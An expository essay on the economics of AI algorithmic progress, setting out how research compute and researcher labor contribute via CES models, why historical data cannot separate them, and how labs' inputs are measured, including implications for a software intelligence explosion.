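# Separating the contributions of compute and researchers to algorithmic progress in AI

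## Researchers, experiment compute and the quantities to be separated

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in the methods for training AI systems, including network designs, training procedures, and ways of selecting and preparing data. As these methods improve, training a system of a given ability takes less computation, or "compute". The usual measure of this progress is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the training compute required for a fixed level of capability. If a level of performance took 100 units of compute last year and takes 50 now, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

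Better algorithms come from researchers who have ideas and from experiments that show which ideas work. Researchers can rarely predict from theory how a change to a large neural network will turn out, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. At the leading companies, the number of researchers and the compute for experiments have both grown quickly at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

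The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, shows why the experiments can require a lot of compute. It brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If a team trained a small transformer and a small network of an older type on the same text with the same compute, the transformer would do only a little better, and the team might well shelve it. The same comparison with a far larger compute budget would show a wide gap.

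Instead of doing a large training run, a clever team can train models at several small sizes, plot how performance changes with size, and extrapolate. The researchers' work then replaces at least some of the compute, and much of the dispute is about how far this substitution can go. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) sets out both positions. One is that more labor might substitute for more experiments, because researchers could better design and select the ones a lab does run. The other is that ideas must eventually be tested in experiments that need a lot of compute, however good the researchers are.

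### Three uses of the same chips

Research compute, K, is the compute used for experiments, and training compute, T, is the compute used for the final run that produces a released model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into final training runs. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other work, so not quite all of it went on experiments in the strict sense. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference, which means running finished models, chiefly to serve users.

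Research inference compute, the newest kind, runs AI agents that write code and carry out other research work. Economists of AI research count a chip that trains a test model as part of K, and a chip that runs a coding agent as part of research labor, L, along with human staff. This distinction matters now, but it hardly matters for the years before 2025, because Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labor then, though they call 2024 borderline. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the rates that outside developers pay, and that the 90th-percentile user was above $7,000. Cunningham and colleagues quote an earlier OpenAI statement, from July, that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

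### Progress as an equation

Most of this literature writes algorithmic progress in a form that goes back to the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

dA/dt = θ · A^(1−β) · F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency, A, rises. F is research effort, which combines compute and labor into a single quantity, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, θ · F^λ / A^β. More research effort raises this growth rate and, if β is positive, higher efficiency lowers it.

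The exponent λ measures how strongly the current rate of progress depends on current research effort. With λ = 0.5, doubling research effort speeds up progress by 41%. Whitfill and Wu restrict λ to 1 or less to allow for a penalty when many people work in parallel.

The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become. With β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless effort rises to compensate.

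Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the return to research. For the growth rate of A to stay constant, F^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so A grows r times as fast as F. With r = 1.4, ten doublings of research effort eventually yield fourteen doublings of efficiency.

In practice, that last value is close to one. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the parameters for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues average the central estimates from the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. This λ violates Whitfill and Wu's restriction, and the 90% interval for r extends below 1 in two of the three fields, so the averages are useful for calculations but little else.

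It remains to say how compute and labor make up F. The standard choice is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

F(K, L) = [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is a weight between 0 and 1. We can assume without loss of generality that doubling both inputs doubles F, because λ accounts for any other returns to scale.

The output elasticity of compute, ε_K, is the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1% and labor stays fixed. The elasticity of labor, ε_L, is defined the same way, with compute fixed. If ε_K = 0.6, then 1% more compute raises the research effort of the same staff by 0.6%. Doubling both inputs doubles F, so the two elasticities add up to 1, and ε_L in this example is 0.4.

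The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually estimate it from how input use responds to prices. If σ = 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a cost-minimizing lab to use about 2% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 0, a lab needs them in fixed proportion, like drivers and buses. The exponent ρ expresses σ on another scale, so σ = 2 gives ρ = 0.5, and σ = 0.5 gives ρ = −1. At σ = 1, where ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function K^γ · L^(1−γ), whose output elasticities stay at γ and 1−γ whatever the mix of inputs.

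### Joint return, split and substitution

It is easy to confuse the joint return to both inputs (λ, β and their ratio r), the split between them at today's mix (ε_K and ε_L), and σ. A small calculation shows how they differ. If a lab has one unit of compute and one of labor, equally weighted, both elasticities start at 0.5. We can then compute its research effort under three values of σ.

| Change from today's mix | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
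|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ×2 and labor ×2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Labor ×2, compute fixed | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| Labor ×10, compute fixed | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| Labor ×100, compute fixed | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |

Doubling both inputs gives the same effort in every column. A lab that always expanded this way could estimate its joint return from the progress that followed, but it could not estimate σ. Doubling labor alone also gives nearly the same effort in each column, because the effect of a modest change depends mainly on the elasticity at the starting point, which is 0.5 in all three. The value of σ makes a large difference only when the mix of inputs changes drastically. A hundredfold increase in labor alone raises effort thirtyfold if σ is 2, but less than twofold if σ is 0.5.

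The reason is that the split changes with the ratio of compute to labor. In the CES function, ε_K/ε_L equals γ/(1−γ) · (K/L)^ρ. When labor doubles and compute stays fixed, compute's elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if σ is 0.5, because compute has become the scarce input, but falls to 0.41 if σ is 2.

Published work does mix these quantities. Chan and colleagues define r for labor alone, with compute roughly constant, and note that this makes it smaller than a return to all inputs together. But they take λ and β from Ho and Whitfill, whose equation applies λ to F, which includes compute. Ho and Whitfill obtained the values by counting published papers, and they treat the paper count as a proxy for the number of researchers in one place and for F in another. An r of 1.4 based on their values therefore looks more like a return to all inputs together. Estimating the return to labor alone would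 still require discounting it for compute's share of the work.

### When compute stands still

The split between researchers and experiment compute matters for future progress mainly if labs can't keep expanding both. Much of the literature is about such a case, a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research, better algorithms supply more AI researchers, and progress drives further progress without any new chips.

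Whitfill and Wu analyse it by freezing everything except A. They suppose that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher and takes c units of compute to run. With H human researchers and a fixed amount I of research inference compute, labor becomes

L = H + A · I/c

since each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many copies. The human term soon stops mattering. Chan and colleagues put the workforce that OpenAI's present inference compute could sustain at somewhere between 2 million and 200 million, if AI researchers of expert level cost about as much to run as today's systems. After that L simply grows in proportion to A.

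This step is weak because A measures the compute for training a system, while the number of copies depends on the compute for running one. Gains in training efficiency give a lab more capable AI researchers without increasing their number. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to these gains, and concede that this assumption is potentially questionable.

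Under this assumption, the growth rate of A is θ · F^λ / A^β, and whether it rises or falls as A rises depends on σ.

If σ is above 1, abundant labor can make up for the missing compute. F eventually grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress keeps accelerating if λ > β. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that, starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

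If σ equals 1, labor's elasticity stays constant at ε_L, so F grows as A^(ε_L) and the condition for acceleration becomes ε_L · λ > β. Ho and Whitfill take ε_K to be about two thirds, which leaves one third for labor. Then ε_L · λ is 0.47, well short of 1.01, and each doubling of A takes about 46% longer than the last. With these values of λ and β, labor's elasticity would have to exceed 0.72 for progress to accelerate. The same λ and β can therefore imply that progress accelerates or slows, depending on how research effort divides between labor and compute, which λ and β don't determine.

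If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on effort. The ceiling can be high, and Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, puts it at about 30 times today's pace for ρ = −0.2. Once F stops growing, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so progress keeps accelerating only if β < 0, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. But then a fixed team of humans would also produce an explosion, even without automation. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and the record of other technologies gives it little support. Their two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1, so they don't settle whether the ceiling exists.

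All three conditions concern the long run. A lab with σ below 1 could still see a large temporary speed-up before reaching its ceiling. A lab that meets the condition for acceleration would eventually run out of improvements that physics and mathematics allow.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

A fixed stock of chips can still support more experiments as A rises, because experiments are largely training runs and A by definition measures how much training a chip delivers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* made a version of this point in March 2025, arguing that algorithmic improvements have historically raised the efficiency of experiments as well as of full training runs, so both could keep speeding up.

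In the public discussion of Whitfill and Wu's work, this point became a formal objection. If doubling A lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, both inputs to F double. Effort becomes F(A·K, A·I/c), which equals A · F(K, I/c) because multiplying both inputs by A multiplies F by A. Effort therefore grows in proportion to A for any value of σ. The condition for acceleration is then λ > β in all three cases, and the long-run result does not depend on how easily one input substitutes for the other.

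The two efficiencies may improve at different rates. Agents mostly use inference and experiments mostly use training, and a technique that reduces the compute needed for one may not help the other. Suppose that the number of experiments a lab can run grows only as A^q, with q between 0 and 1. When σ is below 1, the slower-growing input determines F's long-run growth, so F eventually grows as A^q and acceleration requires q · λ > β. With the values above, q would have to be larger than 0.72, which means that experiments would have to benefit from most, but not all, of the efficiency gains.

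Whitfill and Wu reply that if a small test is a poor guide to what works in a large model, the useful unit is a near-frontier experiment, one whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest current training run. A lab can run x · K/T of these, where x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate. If runs at a thousandth of frontier size are informative enough, x = 1000. A better algorithm raises what the research chips can do from K to A·K, but it also raises what the training chips can do from T to A·T, so near-frontier experiments must be larger too. The A cancels in the ratio A·K/(A·T), so the lab can run exactly as many near-frontier experiments as before, and the ceiling applies again if σ is below 1.

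The cancellation assumes that x is constant, and Whitfill and Wu state that this requires AI researchers to be no better than humans at extrapolating from small runs. If AI researchers are better, and keep improving, the number of informative experiments rises without any new chips. A lab could also avoid the cancellation by not pushing the frontier. If it kept training models of a fixed capability with less and less compute, which might be possible for a while, every efficiency gain would allow more experiments at that level.

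Both ways out depend on how much researchers can learn from experiments that use little compute, and there is little evidence on this. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments need more compute as frontier models grow, and point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports less encouraging work from his group at the University of Chicago, in which the algorithmic improvements that helped most at scale took the most compute to find and validate. A lab that stopped scaling up its largest models could get very good at building today's models with less compute, but miss an advance as important as the transformer if its advantage appeared only in models larger than the lab trained.

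## Why inputs that grow together hide their separate effects

The most obvious evidence on compute and labor is the AI companies' own record. By Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year between 2022 and 2025 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in language models roughly tripled each year. An economist would normally use figures like these to estimate each input's contribution by regressing progress on the inputs. The regression fails here for several reasons that are easy to confuse. A longer record would fix some of these problems, but no amount of the same kind of data would fix the others.

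### Correlated inputs

Suppose that research effort is Cobb-Douglas. Writing g_A for the growth rate of A and taking logarithms of g_A = θ · F^λ / A^β gives an equation that a linear regression can fit:

ln g_A = ln θ + λε_K · ln K + λε_L · ln L − β · ln A

Such a regression learns about compute only from the times when ln K differed from what the other variables would have predicted. To see how much this costs, regress ln K on the other variables and keep the remainder. If those variables account for a share R² of the variation in ln K, the remainder has a variance of (1−R²) · Var(ln K). The coefficient on compute equals the one from a simple regression on this remainder alone, so its standard error is

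s / √(n · (1−R²) · Var(ln K))

where n is the number of observations and s the typical size of the noise. Correlation therefore multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1−R²). If K and L are the only two variables and their logs have a correlation of 0.98, R² is 0.96 and the factor is about 5. It would take 25 times as many observations to get back the precision that uncorrelated inputs would have given.

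If the correlation between compute and researchers raises the standard error of each coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5, an estimated coefficient of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 1.6, which is too wide to be much use. But if both inputs vary equally, the sum of the two coefficients still has a standard error of only 0.1, while their difference has a standard error of 1.0. The data therefore give a fairly precise estimate of the inputs' combined effect but almost no information about how much each contributed.

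Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had this problem in *Estimating Idea Production*, even with a longer record than AI has. They used US productivity as A and the number of US researchers as the input, from 1948 to 2014. The two series have a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 annual observations give about as much information on λ and β separately as 3 uncorrelated ones would. The best fit was λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 2.5, and they could not reject λ = 0, which would mean that researchers had no effect. After they excluded runs with a negative λ, their estimate of the ratio r was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06.

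In AI, K, L and A have all risen together, so R² is higher still. The record is also very short. Erdil and colleagues calculate that fitting θ, λ and β requires at least four values of A, even without noise. Dividing F between compute and labor adds γ and σ and raises the minimum to six. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate.

### One growth equation with two unknowns

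Steady growth is the extreme case of this problem. If g_A is constant, A grows r times as fast as F, so r = g_A/g_F, where g_F is the growth rate of effort. The definition of the output elasticities gives g_F = ε_K · g_K + ε_L · g_L, where g_K and g_L are the growth rates of the inputs. Therefore:

r = λ/β = g_A / (ε_K · g_K + ε_L · g_L)

Since ε_L is 1 − ε_K, this is one equation with two unknowns, r and ε_K. Another ten years of growth at the same rates would give the same equation.

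Ho and Whitfill's rates, in natural logs, are g_K = 1.3 from OpenAI's compute spending, g_L = 0.85 from its staff counts and g_A = 1.1 from estimates of training efficiency. They set ε_K to 0.67 because they think about two thirds of research money goes on compute. The table compares this value with a much lower and a much higher one.

| ε_K | Growth of effort | Joint return r | Return to labor alone (ε_L · r) | Return to compute alone (ε_K · r) |
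|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.79 |

All three rows fit the record exactly. The joint return varies by about a third across them, while the return to labor alone varies more than tenfold.

However the contributions are split between compute and researchers, r must lie between g_A/g_K (0.85) and g_A/g_L (1.29). A study that measured only compute would get the first value. A study that measured only researchers would get the second and attribute the whole return to them. Erdil and colleagues warn about this omission, giving the example of software research to which growth in experiment compute also contributed.

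The closer the growth rates of researchers and compute are, the tighter the bounds on r, the return to research, and the less we can learn from the historical record about how much each input contributes. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, algorithmic efficiency, staff and experiment compute all triple each year, so the return to research is 1 however the work divides between researchers and compute. They can therefore calculate the return without the spending shares, which they don't know.

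The range from 0.85 to 1.29 is fairly narrow, but it includes 1, the threshold for a software intelligence explosion when σ is above 1. With these growth rates, r exceeds 1 only if ε_K is below 0.56. In the Cobb-Douglas case, labor alone has to exceed the threshold, which requires ε_K to be below 0.16. So the split between compute and labor matters even for conclusions that seem to depend only on their joint return.

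All of this assumes that g_A was constant. If input growth had recently sped up, the rate of progress would not yet have fully adjusted, and dividing the growth rates would understate r. Erdil and colleagues find that this shortcut can mislead when λ is small.

### Why σ leaves so little trace

The elasticity of substitution is harder still to recover. Kmenta (1967), in *On Estimation of the CES Production Function*, derived an approximation that shows why. In the notation used here it reads

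ln F ≈ γ · ln K + (1−γ) · ln L + ½ · ρ · γ(1−γ) · (ln K − ln L)²

The first two terms are the Cobb-Douglas function. The elasticity σ enters only through ρ in the last term, where ρ multiplies the square of the log ratio of the inputs. The approximation is good when σ is near 1 and gets worse as σ moves away from 1, but the conclusion also holds for the exact function.

If the ratio of compute to labor never changes, the last term is a constant. A regression then cannot separate it from ln θ, so the data contain no information about σ. If the ratio grows steadily, the last term is a smooth curve in time. At Ho and Whitfill's rates, ln K − ln L grows by 0.45 a year, so with units chosen to make K and L equal at the start, the square is 0.2 · t² after t years. With σ above 1, research effort would seem to speed up slightly over time. But θ may have drifted upward over the same years, perhaps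 because a new approach such as reasoning models made easy improvements available, and that would produce the same pattern.

The term that depends on σ is also small. Over three years at these rates, compute grows 49-fold and labor 13-fold. With γ = 0.67, the exact CES function gives a 35-fold rise in research effort if σ is 2, 32-fold if σ is 1, and 25-fold if σ is 0.5. The highest and lowest differ by 0.31 in logs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that include 3-fold and 3.5-fold gains per year, which differ by 0.46 in logs over three years. Even these two estimates, which agree fairly well, therefore differ by more than the effect σ would have had on A's growth.

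### Inputs that change in quality

Kmenta's formula also treats a researcher in 2025 as the same input as a researcher in 2022. In practice the usefulness of each input changes, and it can change at different speeds, which economists call biased technical change. Let B_K and B_L stand for the usefulness of a unit of compute and of a researcher, so that the effective inputs are B_K · K and B_L · L. If a lab minimizes its costs, the ratio of its compute spending to its labor spending equals ε_K/ε_L, and with a CES function this spending ratio grows at the rate

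ρ · (g_K − g_L + b)

where b is the growth rate of B_K/B_L.

If a lab always spends two thirds of its research money on compute while its ratio of compute to labor grows by 0.45 a year, its spending ratio does not change, so the expression must be zero. It could be zero because ρ = 0, which means σ = 1. But it is also zero for every value of ρ if b is −0.45, which means that researchers become 57% more useful each year relative to a unit of compute. In that case, the lab's accounts are consistent with any σ.

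Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved a general version in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change*. Suppose an economist has a complete record of a firm's output, inputs and input prices, and allows the production function to change over time in any way. Then for any elasticity of substitution, some changing production function has that elasticity and generates exactly the same record. Each date supplies one point on that date's production function and, through the prices, the slope at that point. The elasticity, σ, describes how the slope changes along the curve, so measuring it requires a second point on the same curve, but the curve has moved by the time the firm reaches a second point.

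The curve probably doesn't move slowly in AI research, as one might hope it does in most industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers put their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff put theirs at about 4 times. They rightly find these figures hard to interpret, but gains anywhere near this size would matter for b if a study counted only people as labor.

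The productivity of compute, B_K, has also changed, but it is unclear in which direction. B_K rises if better algorithms let experiments use less compute, but falls if only near-frontier experiments count. According to an estimate quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, faster than the 3.7-fold growth in OpenAI's total compute. If compute is measured by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, its ratio to labor has been falling by roughly 1.0 a year in logs instead of rising by 0.45. So the definition of an experiment can determine whether an estimate of σ is above or below 1, as it did for Whitfill and Wu.

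Economists get around the theorem by restricting how technology may change. They usually assume that σ is constant, that B_K and B_L each grow along a smooth path, and that firms minimize costs. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) tested how well this works in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* by simulating economies with a known σ and checking which methods recovered it. Single-equation methods often did badly. Expressing all the series relative to a common base point, and then estimating the production function together with the equations for how firms choose their inputs, worked much better.

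The restrictions help because, under them, any sudden movement must come from substitution. Suppose K/L jumps by an extra 0.45 in logs in one year, while B_K/B_L keeps to its path. The spending ratio then rises by an extra 25% if σ is 2 and falls by 36% if σ is 0.5, a difference that could show up in accounts. For AI labs, the weak restriction is that B_K/B_L follows a smooth path. Coding agents arrived within about a year, and a jump in B_L would look like a response to prices. The joint method also needs data on output, but nobody observes research effort, F, directly. Economists observe only A, which depends on F through λ and β and responds with a delay.

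### Money follows promising results

Labs choose how much of each input to use, and they choose with knowledge that an outside economist lacks. Marschak and Andrews raised this objection to production functions in general in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production* (1944). A firm that is unusually productive, for reasons that don't appear in the data, will tend to use more of every input. A regression then attributes output to the inputs that was due to the hidden advantage.

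For example, an early experiment at a lab might show that a new training method works. Managers then move researchers and chips to it, investors hear about it and fund more of both, and a year of fast progress follows. Some of that progress would have come without the extra resources, because the method was good.

In terms of the growth equation, θ rose along with F. If θ grows at a rate g_θ, steady growth requires β · g_A = g_θ + λ · g_F, and dividing the growth rates gives

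g_A/g_F = r + g_θ / (β · g_F)

In Ho and Whitfill's central case, with β = 1, the measured return of 0.96 would overstate a true return of about 0.78 if θ grew by 0.2 a year. The bias can also go the other way. A lab whose research is going badly might spend more to catch up, and its inputs would look less productive than they are.

The estimated split between compute and labor depends on which input responds faster to news that a project is promising. A lab can move chips from one project to another almost at once, but hiring takes months. In monthly data, compute would therefore rise just as a promising project began to pay off, and the regression would attribute too much of the progress to compute. Over several years, labor might respond faster, because building new data centers takes longer than hiring teams.

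The common remedy of using last year's inputs, on the grounds that this year's progress can't have caused them, doesn't work well here because investors provide money in anticipation of progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs fund most of their spending with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect, and much less of it with current revenue.

### Duplicated work or scarce compute?

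Suppose an economist overcomes all this and finds that adding researchers, with compute fixed, speeds up progress only a little. That could be because the researchers are waiting for chips, which is the more obvious explanation, or because they are getting in each other's way.

Trammell (2026) develops this alternative in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory with twice the machines and workers can at least double its output, but a lab with twice the researchers and chips may not make twice the progress, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. More inputs help only if the lab can divide its research into different tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results.

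Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, uses the term "parallelization technology" for the means of using many research inputs at once. One of his examples is Anthropic's agent teams, which let more AI agents work on a single project. He assumes that useful research effort is limited by either the raw inputs or this technology, whichever is scarcer. When the technology is scarcer, adding researchers or chips won't help until someone develops better ways of organizing the work. Experiments are also limited because some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but only something like faster chips can shorten each run.

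Trammell's ceiling looks much like the ceiling on effort that arises when σ is below 1, and a lab could easily mistake one for the other, but his would exist even if labor could replace compute perfectly. He thinks a shortage of inputs has usually been the tighter limit in the past, though this is a judgment, not an estimate. If he is right, the historical record also contains little evidence about the ceiling that would matter after automation. AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their logs. They might also duplicate more of each other's work, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

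The standard equation includes duplication only through λ, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes is hard to separate from ideas getting harder to find. The paper also suggests an alternative formula, g_A = θ · ln S, where S is the number of researchers, on the reasoning that a growing population would take on the easily divided tasks first. Under this formula, doubling from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 speeds up progress by 10%, and doubling from 1 million to 2 million by only 5%. The returns to extra researchers fall steadily even though the formula doesn't include compute.

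The next table gives three explanations for why ten times the labor makes progress only 1.8 times as fast.

| Explanation | Labor ×10 | Compute ×10 | Both ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute does most of the work (ε_K = 0.74, σ = 1, λ = 1) | 1.8 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Each input needs the other (ε_K = 0.5, σ = 0.5, λ = 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Work is duplicated (ε_K = 0.5, σ = 1, λ = 0.52) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 |

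Adding compute alone distinguishes the first explanation from the other two. Complementary inputs and duplicated work give the same result when either input is added alone, so they differ only in the last column. A lab should buy chips if the first explanation is right, and expand chips and staff together if the inputs are complementary. If work is being duplicated, it would do better to work on how its teams divide up their research.

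### Variation that would tell them apart

An episode in which compute and labor stop growing together would remedy both correlated inputs and steady growth. Suppose the growth rate of compute fell from 1.3 to 0.5 a year while staff kept growing at 0.85. The three values of ε_K that fitted the record equally well would then imply different growth rates for A. Once progress had settled at its new pace, A would grow 2.5-fold a year if ε_K is 0.2, 1.8-fold if it is 0.67 and 1.6-fold if it is 0.9. Current measurements of A could distinguish the first case from the other two, but they would have to improve to tell the last two apart.

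Measuring σ requires a large change in the ratio of compute to labor, because Kmenta's formula squares the log of that ratio. Suppose one team gets more labor, a second gets more compute, and a third gets both, and we compare the third team's speed-up with the product of the other two. If the inputs have equal weights, λ = 1 and each increase is a doubling, the third team's speed-up is 12% above the product when σ is 0.5 and 6% below it when σ is 2. Noise in research output would probably hide differences that small. With tenfold increases, the third team's speed-up is three times the product when σ is 0.5 and about half of it when σ is 2.

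The change must also be fast, or the comparison must be between teams at a single date. Teams that work in the same month with the same tools and methods share the same B_K and B_L, so changes in technology over time can't explain a difference in their results. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out this comparison, because it concerns a single record over time.

To avoid the problem that Marschak and Andrews raised, a change in inputs must have a cause unrelated to how promising the research looked, such as a late delivery of chips or a lottery. The size and speed of the change don't help. The change should also affect one input much more than the other. A sudden loss of funding that cuts staff and chips in proportion would reveal their joint return but not how much each contributed.

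Detecting duplicated work requires scaling up both inputs together, as in the last column of the table above. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. If the period is short enough, A hardly rises, so ideas barely get harder to find. Weak returns to extra agents would then point to limits on parallel work. The agents' experiment compute would have to grow with their number, because scarce compute would otherwise produce the same weak returns.

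Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give teams randomized amounts of labor and experiment compute, which could meet most of these conditions at once, though they concede it would be expensive. A trial of a few weeks would still provide little information about β, because the effect of β builds up only once A has grown a lot.

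## How labs' inputs and algorithmic progress are measured

Until a lab runs a randomized trial, economists must rely on historical series for labor, compute and efficiency. Labs don't publish any of these regularly, so outsiders piece them together from investor databases, leaked accounts and estimates of the compute used for each released model. Constant proportional errors are harmless in most methods, which use only growth rates or logs. For example, a headcount that is always twice the number of researchers still grows at the right rate. Errors do more damage when they change over time or when the same error affects two series.

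### Who counts as a researcher

Whitfill and Wu take each lab's staff numbers from PitchBook, a commercial database on private companies, which adds a new estimate roughly once a year. The numbers include operations and product staff as well as researchers and engineers. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ratio between the two groups stays constant, in which case including both doesn't bias the results. That seems unlikely for OpenAI, which became a large consumer business during the period. If researchers fell from 60% of its staff to 40% over three years while total staff grew 2.3-fold a year, the number of researchers grew only 2.0-fold a year. The upper bound on r from OpenAI's record would then be 1.54 instead of 1.29.

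Epoch AI's staff counts have the same weakness. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the counts show total staff at frontier labs growing 2- to 3-fold a year over 2023–2025. Their calibration uses threefold, the top of the range. If staff only doubled each year, and labor had a weight of one third in research effort, the calibrated return to research would be 1.14 instead of 1. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately.

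The main alternative is counting papers, which Ho and Whitfill did to estimate λ and β. This includes university researchers, whose ideas the labs use, but the count depends on how the field is defined. For example, the transformer relies on residual connections, shortcuts between layers that came largely from computer vision. Counting only language papers misses the people who developed residual connections, while adding all vision papers would include a lot of work irrelevant to language models.

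Chan and colleagues note that a poorly chosen boundary distorts r unless research outside it grows as fast as research inside it. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the labs. If so, a series that covers only the labs overstates the growth of inputs and understates r. Paper counts also omit research that the labs keep secret.

### What OpenAI's accounts call research

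Nobody outside the labs has data on experiment compute over time, so economists use broader measures. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 3.7-fold annual growth is for OpenAI's total spending on compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, so that growth has not slowed much. But these totals include the cost of serving users, and they measure dollars rather than computation. If the price of computation fell by 30% in a year, spending 3.7 times as much would buy 5.3 times as much computation.

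Cunningham and colleagues instead use the world's total stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold a year, and round this to threefold. According to a more recent figure from Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to match. Whichever figure is used, there is little basis for assuming that one lab's experiments grow as fast as the world's supply of chips.

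Estimating a lab's research compute from its total compute requires knowing how the lab divides it. The best-known figures come from The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI started from the same accounts when it estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, although the two splits seem to contradict each other.

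The $1 billion was amortized, meaning that OpenAI had spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and counted $2 billion as the cost incurred in 2024. It could not find out how OpenAI distinguishes research from training, so it added the two together to get $5 billion. It separately estimated that the final runs of the released models had cost about $500 million. If both estimates are right, about $2.5 billion of what OpenAI called training spending went to something other than final runs.

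| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Research | Training | Research per unit of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $1 billion | $3 billion | 0.33 |
| With research costs counted when incurred | $2 billion | $3 billion | 0.67 |
| With only final runs counted as training | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 9 |

The last row is the closest to K and T as defined here, but its figures are rough. The $5 billion comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Most of the $500 million was for training a single model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that this training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of these ranges give just under $400 million, but the true cost could easily be half or double that.

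OpenAI does not seem unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose compute they could estimate only to within a factor of ten. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%.

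Denain and Wu warn that the ratio depends on whether it is measured in dollars or operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle while researchers debug. If experiments got half as much computation per dollar as final runs, OpenAI's ratio of 9 in dollars would be only 4.5 in operations. This matters because estimates of T are usually in operations, while estimates of K start from dollars.

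### Research compute inferred from training runs

Whitfill and Wu needed research compute for four labs over as many as eleven years, but knew how compute was split for only one lab in one year. They therefore used Epoch AI's model database to add up the training compute of the models each lab released each year, then multiplied the total by one third. When a lab released no major model in a year, they carried over the previous year's figure. They call this estimate their coarsest variable.

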